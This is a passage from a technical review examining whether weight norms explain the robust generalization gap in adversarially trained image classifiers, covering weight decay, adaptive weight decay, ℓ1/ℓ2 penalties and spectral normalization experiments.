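Liu and colleagues measure sparsity, which isn't a weight norm either, as the share of weights whose absolute value is below 1% of the largest. If a layer has 1,000 weights of 0.05, its sparsity is zero, its Frobenius norm is 1.6 and its absolute weights sum to 50. If one weight then grows to 10, sparsity rises to 99.9%, because 0.05 is now below the threshold of 0.1. The Frobenius norm also rises, to 10.1, and the sum of absolute weights rises to 60.

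The theorem for transformers treats the attention layer as a fixed matrix with limited norms. In a real transformer, the weights that mix the patches depend on the image, so an attack can change them too. The norm product assumes the same matrices for every input, so it can't be applied to such a network without modification.

Other results from the study suggest that much of the ranking reflects how much a network specializes in the attack it trained on. When Liu and colleagues reduced the patch size of PVTv2 from 4 to 1, its accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks rose from 46.5% to 54.6%, but its accuracy under all attacks fell from 33.5% to 21.1%. Both new figures are close to those of a WideResNet.

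Some evidence suggests that sparsity matters. On CIFAR-10, the sparsity of ResNet was 0.15 and that of ViT, an early vision transformer, was 0.65. On ImageNet, the figures were 0.92 and 0.95, and ViT's lead in accuracy under all attacks shrank from 14.9 points to 4.7. But two architectures are too few to separate the effect of sparsity from that of the dataset. If sparsity does matter, the (1,∞) norm, which adds up absolute weights, would be a more natural measure for these networks than the Frobenius norm.

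### CIFAR-100 and other datasets

The weight norms of standard and adversarially trained networks differ in the same direction on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. It is less clear whether norms track the gap within CIFAR-100, because adversarially trained networks generalize so poorly there. When Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 10,000 CIFAR-100 images, it correctly classified 12% of attacked test images, compared with 19% when they used 50,000 training images. They caution against inferring trends in the norms from these results.

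A training set of 10,000 images with 100 classes has only 100 images per class, compared with 1,000 for a CIFAR-10 subset of the same size. If the network fits nearly all of its attacked training images, the robust generalization gap is about 88 points with 10,000 images and 81 points with 50,000. Both gaps are close to the maximum, so there is little variation for the weight norms to explain.

The gap also shrinks much less than it would if it followed the factor of 1/√n in the bounds. That factor falls by a factor of 2.24 when n goes from 10,000 to 50,000, which would take the gap from 88 to 39 points. Either the norm-to-margin ratio roughly doubled as n grew, or the gap doesn't follow the bounds, which is more plausible for a gap so close to its limit.

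Other datasets have robust generalization gaps but no matching measurements of weight norms. Rice and colleagues found robust overfitting on SVHN and ImageNet but recorded only error rates. Xu and Zhang's index for SVHN combines norms with curvature. Kim and colleagues computed norm products for ImageNet networks from RobustBench, but only across different architectures, where the products are least informative.

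### More training images, larger norms

Varying the number of training images is a useful test of the link because it should move the gap and the norms in opposite directions. More images narrow the gap but are harder to fit, which may require larger norms.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed this with standard training on MNIST. They trained fully connected networks with five layers of 1,024 units, updating the weights after each image. Training stopped when 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10. This rule makes networks trained on different numbers of images comparable, because they all fit their training images to the same standard.

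With n training images, they found approximately the following:

| Quantity | Growth with n | Effect of ten times as many images |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | n^−0.43 | falls to 37% of its value |
| Product of spectral norms | n | 10 times as large |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | at least n^0.4 | at least 2.5 times as large |
| Norm-based bounds | at least n^0.68 | at least 4.8 times as large |

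Because the margin is fixed at 10, the norm-to-margin ratio grows as fast as the norm product, in proportion to the training-set size n. The bounds divide this ratio by √n, so they still grow as √n times a further factor that depends on how far the weights have moved. Training error is at most about 1%, so the generalization gap is nearly the same as the test error. The gap shrinks while the ratio and the bounds grow.

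The result depends on the training conditions. Nagarajan and Kolter found that the bounds behave better with larger batches, and say their conclusions may not apply to training with weight decay. Raising γ above 10 didn't remove the growth.

Nagarajan and Kolter also proved that the problem goes beyond the choice of norm. The usual proofs rely on uniform convergence, a guarantee that covers every network in a class at once. They constructed examples in which this guarantee fails even if the class contains only networks that training could produce and that have a low test error.

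The earlier classifier that learned from one noisy image shows how this can happen. It classifies almost every new clean image correctly. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in its training image and keep the pattern, the score is the squared length of the pattern minus that of the noise, or 10,000 − 250,000 = −240,000, so the classifier gets the reversed image wrong. That image was as likely to be drawn as the original. So for any training image, there is an equally likely image that would have produced a classifier with almost no true error that still gets this training image wrong. A guarantee that covers all these classifiers at once has to allow a difference of nearly 100 percentage points between the error on the training image and the true error.

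The failure on clean images in this example doesn't automatically carry over to the robust gap. At a perturbation radius of 0.5, the classifier's robust gap is close to 100 points, so a guarantee that allows for such a gap isn't loose.

The VGG networks of Xiao and colleagues come closest to a direct test of whether norms also grow faster than the bounds' √n under adversarial training. From 10,000 to 50,000 images, the bound would rise only if the norm-to-margin ratio grew by more than a factor of √5, or 2.24. If the ratio grew in proportion to n, as on MNIST, it would become five times as large. The VGG-11 norm products on CIFAR-10 span about a factor of ten across all training-set sizes and both kinds of training, so their growth with n could be above or below √5. These networks also used weight decay, for which Nagarajan and Kolter make an exception.

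In Kim and colleagues' grid, the Frobenius product has a τ of 0.35 with the gap among networks that differ only in whether they were trained with extra images. That figure doesn't show whether the networks with extra images had the larger or smaller product, so it doesn't settle the question either. The released networks would allow a direct comparison of the norms with and without the extra images.

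## Whether reducing the norms reduces the gap

The comparisons so far use whatever norms training produced. A stronger test is to train the same network on the same images against the same attack, while deliberately keeping the weight norms smaller, and see whether the gap narrows.

The usual tool is weight decay. With g as the gradient of the loss, each update of the weights w is

$$w \;\leftarrow\; w - \eta\, g - \eta\lambda\, w,$$

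where η is the step size and λ the weight decay. This amounts to adding a penalty of λ/2 times the squared length of the weights to the loss, which is why it also goes by the name ℓ2 regularization.

A narrower gap is not enough to show that the treatment worked, because the gap also narrows when the network gets worse on its training images. These invented networks show the possibilities:

| Network | Attacked training error | Attacked test error | Robust gap |
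|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 10% | 55% | 45 points |
| Better on test images | 10% | 48% | 38 points |
| Worse on training images | 35% | 55% | 20 points |
| Both | 35% | 48% | 13 points |

The network that only got worse on training images has a much narrower gap than the one that only got better on test images, but it is no more resistant to attack than the untreated network. According to the norm explanation, reducing the norms should lower test error under attack while leaving training error about the same. If the gap narrows only because training error rose, norms aren't needed to explain it.

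### Stronger weight decay in VGG networks

Xiao and colleagues trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 adversarially with and without weight decay. In both architectures, weight decay lowered the product of Frobenius norms and narrowed the robust gap. Most of their networks fit nearly all attacked training images. If these did too, the gap must have narrowed because error on attacked test images fell, and this result is the most favourable of their weight-decay results for the norm explanation.

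They then tried weight decays from 1 × 10⁻³ to 9 × 10⁻³, which are 2 to 18 times their usual 5 × 10⁻⁴. Training error was lowest at 1 × 10⁻³ and rose as the weight decay increased. They report that the gap was narrowest between about 3 × 10⁻³ and 7 × 10⁻³. From 6 × 10⁻³ on, where the margin is negative, training error was above 5%. At 9 × 10⁻³ the network learned nothing, and training and test error were both 90%, the rate for random guessing among ten classes.

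Those last two errors are equal, so the gap at 9 × 10⁻³ is zero, the narrowest in the sweep, even though that network failed completely. Xiao and colleagues nevertheless place the minimum at intermediate values and say the gap may stabilize or rise slightly at very high ones. A gap that ends at zero can't do either unless it was already about zero.

The attacked test error probably did not fall below its level at the usual setting anywhere in this range, because Xiao and colleagues describe 5 × 10⁻⁴ as the best value for accuracy under attack. If that holds for these networks, the gap narrows in the sweep only because the networks fit the training data less well. Xiao and colleagues call this a trade-off between training accuracy and generalization, but the networks would be losing training accuracy without gaining any accuracy on attacked test images.

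### Two numbers from the sweep

The evidence for larger norms after adversarial training included one pair of exact values, 6.01 × 10¹² for adversarial training and 1.90 × 10¹² for standard training. Xiao and colleagues call both values weight norms. The adversarial training value is the smallest they found in this sweep, at a weight decay of 4 × 10⁻³.

But the numbers are probably norm-to-margin ratios. In the same appendix, the Frobenius norm falls steadily as weight decay increases, so the smallest norm should occur at 9 × 10⁻³, or at 5 × 10⁻³ if we count only runs with a positive margin. A minimum at 4 × 10⁻³ makes sense for the ratio, because the margin in its denominator approaches zero shortly before 6 × 10⁻³, which can push the ratio up while the norm is still falling. The 2022 preprint also introduces the figure immediately after stating where the ratio turns negative.

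The distinction matters because the margins at this setting may differ a lot. Suppose the fifth-percentile margin is 8 for the standard-trained network and 1 for the adversarially trained one. The norm products are then 1.5 × 10¹³ and 6.0 × 10¹², so the adversarially trained network has the smaller product. This happens whenever its margin is less than about a third of the standard-trained network's. So if the two numbers are ratios, we can't tell from them which network has the larger norm product.

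Xiao and colleagues also claim that at a weight decay of 10⁻², just beyond the published sweep, training fails completely, yet the adversarially trained network still has larger norms than the standard-trained one. This is hard to reconcile with their hypothesis that networks need large norms to fit attacked images, because a network that has failed to learn has not fit them. If its norms are larger anyway, something else about adversarial training enlarges them, and the larger norms in the eight VGG pairs are no longer good evidence for the hypothesis.

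The large norms of a failed network are also strange. With a step size of 0.1, this weight decay removes 0.1% of every weight per update. If nothing opposed it, the weights would halve about every 700 updates and shrink almost to zero over 100 epochs. Some gradient must keep pushing them outwards even though the network learns nothing. Batch normalization makes this possible because it cancels a layer's scale. If the claim is right, it fits the capacity hypothesis less well than the view that these raw norms reflect the mechanics of training.

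### Penalties on the weights against early stopping

Rice and colleagues tested whether penalties on the weights can prevent robust overfitting. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks with a radius of 8/255, using either an ℓ2 penalty or an ℓ1 penalty, which adds up the absolute weights instead of their squares. They tried a range of strengths for each penalty and kept the best. They did the same for cutout, which hides a square patch of each training image, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images.

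| Method | Attacked test error, best checkpoint | Attacked test error, last five epochs |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% |

Plain adversarial training with early stopping reached 46.9%. Neither penalty comes close to that when training runs to the end, and both do worse than cutout and mixup, which don't act on the weights. With early stopping, the best checkpoint with the ℓ2 penalty is half a point better than the plain network, about the size of the chance variation on 10,000 test images, and the best one with the ℓ1 penalty is 1.7 points worse.

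The ℓ1 results are disappointing given the theory. The bound of Yin and colleagues no longer depends on the number of pixels if the sum of absolute weights is capped, so an ℓ1 penalty is the natural one to try. In the deep network of Rice and colleagues, robust accuracy fell 4.4 points from the best checkpoint to the end of training with an ℓ1 penalty, compared with 8.8 points with an ℓ2 penalty. But half of that improvement comes from the ℓ1 network having a worse best checkpoint.

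Rice and colleagues give the strength of their best-performing ℓ2 penalty as 5 × 10⁻³ in one place and 5 × 10⁻² in another, which is 10 or 100 times the usual weight decay. Either way, the network still overfitted. They found that neither penalty could remove robust overfitting completely without regularizing the network so heavily that it could no longer learn well. This agrees with the VGG sweep, where the gap closed only after the network had stopped fitting its training images.

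The norms for these runs weren't published, so we can't tell how far the penalties reduced the norm-to-margin ratio. The norm explanation could still be right if the ratio never fell. But in that case the most obvious way to reduce norms doesn't reduce the quantity in the bounds, and the practical advice that Xiao and colleagues draw from their theory is much less useful.

### From weak to ordinary weight decay

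At lower values, weight decay clearly helps. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* compares the three values that earlier work used most often, on two Wide ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 for 110 epochs. The errors are from the checkpoint with the best accuracy under PGD.

| Network | Weight decay | Clean test error | Test error under PGD | Test error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 14.1% | 50.6% | 53.6% |
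| WRN-34-10 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.9% | 47.9% | 51.3% |
| WRN-34-10 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.9% | 43.4% | 47.8% |
| WRN-34-20 | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.8% | 50.3% | 52.4% |
| WRN-34-20 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.3% | 48.6% | 51.0% |
| WRN-34-20 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 13.0% | 42.4% | 46.7% |

Increasing weight decay fivefold lowers test error under attack by 7 to 8 points. This is a gain in robustness regardless of how training error changed, and it holds under the stronger AutoAttack. It also appears with TRADES, where raising weight decay from 2 × 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ lowered the PGD error of a WRN-34-10 from 45.4% to 42.6%.

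Increasing weight decay from 10⁻⁴ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ makes networks more robust. At around ten times the usual value, the best checkpoint of Rice and colleagues is about as good as it is at the usual value. The VGG sweep starts at 1 × 10⁻³, where most of the benefit has already been gained, and continues to the point of failure. The networks and schedules differ, so the exact turning point is uncertain. It also depends on the activation function. With four alternatives to the ReLU, a weight decay of 5 × 10⁻⁴ gave much worse results than 5 × 10⁻⁵.

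The comparison in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* includes neither norms nor attacked training errors, so it can't show whether the gain at low values is due to smaller norms. Clean test error hardly changes, which is puzzling if smaller norms are the cause, because the norm bounds for clean and attacked images are nearly the same and smaller norms should narrow both gaps. The clean gap could still have narrowed if clean training error rose a little, but the bounds don't describe a mechanism that affects the two kinds of error so differently.

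### Weight decay that follows the gradient

*Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* starts from the dilemma that a small λ leads to robust overfitting and a large one to a poor fit. Even the best fixed value for a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10, 8.9 × 10⁻⁴, still led to some robust overfitting. The proposed method recomputes λ at every update so that the pull of weight decay stays a constant fraction of the pull of the loss:

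$$\lambda_t = \lambda_{\text{awd}}\,\frac{\|g_t\|}{\|w_t\|}.$$

Adaptive weight decay gets stronger when the gradient is large relative to the weights. Its constant λ_awd has to be tuned, as λ does for ordinary weight decay. The search for fixed weight decay covered up to twice as many values, so the adaptive method's better results weren't due to more tuning attempts. Both methods used early stopping on held-out images.

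The study is unusual in reporting norms alongside test results, which it does for six datasets. The norm is the length of the vector of all the network's weights. The study doesn't report the attacked training loss separately, but it can be calculated from another column, which gives the loss plus λ/2 times the squared norm, with λ set to the best fixed value. Each cell in the table below gives fixed weight decay first and adaptive weight decay second.

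| Dataset | Weight norm | Attacked training loss | Test error under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 35.6 → 7.1 | 0.02 → 0.06 | 54.8% → 50.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 51.3 → 13.4 | 0.01 → 1.47 | 77.5% → 72.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.6 → 15.0 | 2.87 → 2.56 | 83.3% → 80.3% |
| SVHN | 102.1 → 5.4 | 1.02 → 1.15 | 55.8% → 52.9% |
| FashionMNIST | 14.4 → 9.1 | 0.42 → 0.40 | 21.3% → 20.8% |
| Flowers | 19.9 → 13.9 | 0.73 → 0.94 | 67.7% → 60.8% |

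On all six datasets, both the norm and the error on attacked test images went down. This is the best support for the norm explanation from any intervention. On Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, the network with smaller weights also fits its attacked training images better, so worse training can't explain the result there. This also counts against the idea that fitting attacked images better requires larger norms. The fit also improves on FashionMNIST, but only by half a point, which may be chance.

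On CIFAR-100, test error fell by 4.6 points while training loss rose from nearly zero to 1.47, so the gap in error must have narrowed considerably, mostly because error rose on the training images. The two CIFAR-10 training losses are so low that both networks would have to fit nearly every attacked training image. That would be odd for checkpoints chosen by early stopping, which usually fit the training data less closely than the final network, so the CIFAR-10 row deserves less weight than the others.

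The baseline also looks weak. With the best fixed weight decay, the WRN-28-10 has an AutoAttack error of 54.8% on CIFAR-10. *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* reports 51.5% for a much smaller ResNet-18 with ordinary weight decay, and 47.8% for a WRN-34-10, which is slightly deeper than the WRN-28-10 and has a lower error than it reached even with adaptive weight decay. One likely reason is that the adaptive study used a cosine schedule for the step size. Rice and colleagues had found that smooth schedules give worse best checkpoints than a sudden drop. Part of the improvement from adaptive weight decay may have come from compensating for an unfavourable schedule.

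### Weight decay as a change in step size

The schedule may matter because weight decay changes how fast a layer learns when batch normalization follows it. This effect could produce the benefits of weight decay without limiting capacity.

Since the length of such a layer's weights doesn't affect the predictions, what matters about an update is the angle by which it turns the weight vector. A longer vector has to move further to turn by the same angle, and its gradient is also smaller. With G again standing for the gradient's length at ‖w‖ = 1, a step turns the vector by about

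$$\text{angle} \approx \frac{\eta\, G}{\|w\|^2}.$$

With η = 0.1 and G = 1, a vector of length 10 turns by 0.001 radians and a vector of length 5 by 0.004. Halving the weights has the same effect as quadrupling the step size. The quantity η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate.

Gradient steps and weight decay balance at ‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ), as before, and the angle there is

$$\text{angle} \approx \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

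The gradient has dropped out. At the balance point, weight decay and step size enter only through their product, and raising one is as good as raising the other. With η = 0.1 and λ = 5 × 10⁻⁴, the weights turn by 0.01 radians per update. When the step size drops to 0.01, the angle falls to about 0.003. Ten times the weight decay would bring it back to 0.01. (Momentum changes the constants.)

On CIFAR-10, robust overfitting begins shortly after the first drop in step size. Stronger weight decay partly undoes this drop, so it may delay overfitting by keeping the steps large. Overfitting could still occur after the second drop at epoch 150, which fits the late rise in error that Rice and colleagues still saw with their ℓ2 penalty. Larger steps also keep training out of sharp regions of the loss, as Xu and Zhang argue, so the benefit could come from staying in flatter regions.

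In normalized layers, weight decay can affect the gap only by changing the effective learning rate. Suppose one run uses weight decay and plain gradient steps. A second run can drop the weight decay and instead raise its step size slightly at every update, just enough to rotate the weights by the same angles. The two runs then make the same predictions throughout, so their gaps are equal, even though the second run's raw norms grow far larger.

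This argument doesn't cover the last layer, which has no normalization after it, or the learned scales inside the normalization. Weight decay on those parameters does limit the scores. However, Rice and colleagues excluded the normalization parameters from their penalties, so in their ResNet-18 the penalty shrank almost only weights whose length has no direct effect on the scores.

Adaptive weight decay changes the effective learning rate even more. If we repeat the calculation with λ_t in place of λ, the balance is at an angle of 2λ_awd per update. The step size also cancels, so the weights keep turning at the same rate when the schedule lowers η. For the CIFAR-10 run, λ_awd was 0.022, which gives 0.044 radians per update. The best fixed weight decay gives about 0.013 at a step size of 0.1 and 0.004 at 0.01. By this estimate, the adaptive network's weights turned about 3 times as fast early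 in training and 10 times as fast later.

That would explain the smaller norms and could explain the better test results, without any causal link between the two. It also fits a benefit that *Improving Robustness with Adaptive Weight Decay* lists separately, that the method is less sensitive to the choice of step size. The paper says only that smaller norms "might contribute" to better generalization, and it suggests that the method keeps training out of steep minima.

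A control would be to train a network with fixed weight decay and a step size that follows the effective learning rate of the adaptive run. If this network reaches the same test error under attack with larger raw norms, the smaller norms in the adaptive run were a by-product.

### Limiting the norms directly

Weight decay limits the norms only indirectly, since larger gradients can offset it during training. Spectral normalization, which Farnia, Zhang and Tse proposed for adversarial training in 2018, sets a hard limit. It estimates each layer's spectral norm and, if the norm exceeds a cap, divides the weights to bring it down to the cap. With a cap of 1.3 on each of 19 layers, the product of the spectral norms can't exceed about 146.

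Farnia, Zhang and Tse backed this with a bound whose dependence on the norms is especially steep. As Jin and colleagues restate it for single-step attacks, the norm term in the bound for clean images is multiplied by (1 + C)², where

$$C = \frac{\varepsilon}{\kappa}\,\Big(\prod_{l}\|W_l\|_\sigma\Big)\sum_{l}\prod_{j\le l}\|W_j\|_\sigma$$

and κ is the smallest gradient the loss may have near the data. For three layers with a spectral norm of 2, the product is 8 and the sum is 2 + 4 + 8 = 14, so C is 112 ε/κ. If spectral normalization reduces each norm to 1, C falls to 3 ε/κ. The product of norms falls 8-fold and C falls 37-fold.

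By this bound, limiting the norms should help more against attacks than on clean images. But the 2023 bound of Xiao, Sun and Luo does not include the extra term C, only the ordinary norm product. By that bound, limiting the norms should help about equally on clean and attacked images.

Capping the spectral norm has two practical difficulties. With batch normalization, the cap has to apply to each layer together with its normalization, or it doesn't change the predictions. The cap also still allows the Frobenius norm to vary widely, and in the large grid of Kim and colleagues the Frobenius norm tracked the gap much more closely, so spectral normalization constrains the norm with less evidence behind it. If it did lower test error under attack, the result would be surprising and useful, because the correlations don't predict it.

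A hard cap is also more likely than mild weight decay to stop the network from fitting its attacked training images, so a narrower gap under spectral normalization is hard to interpret without the training error on those images.

Jin and colleagues' method, S2O, changes the weights without targeting their size. It treats the weights as random variables and penalizes the correlations between them, which it estimates from the correlations between the outputs of each layer. Doubling all the weights of a layer doesn't change these correlations. Jin and colleagues report that S2O improves robustness and generalization, both alone and when added to other forms of adversarial training. Measuring the norm-to-margin ratio before and after applying S2O would help test whether smaller norms explain the improvement. If attacked test error falls at an equal training error while the ratio stays the same,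 the improvement can't have come from smaller norms.
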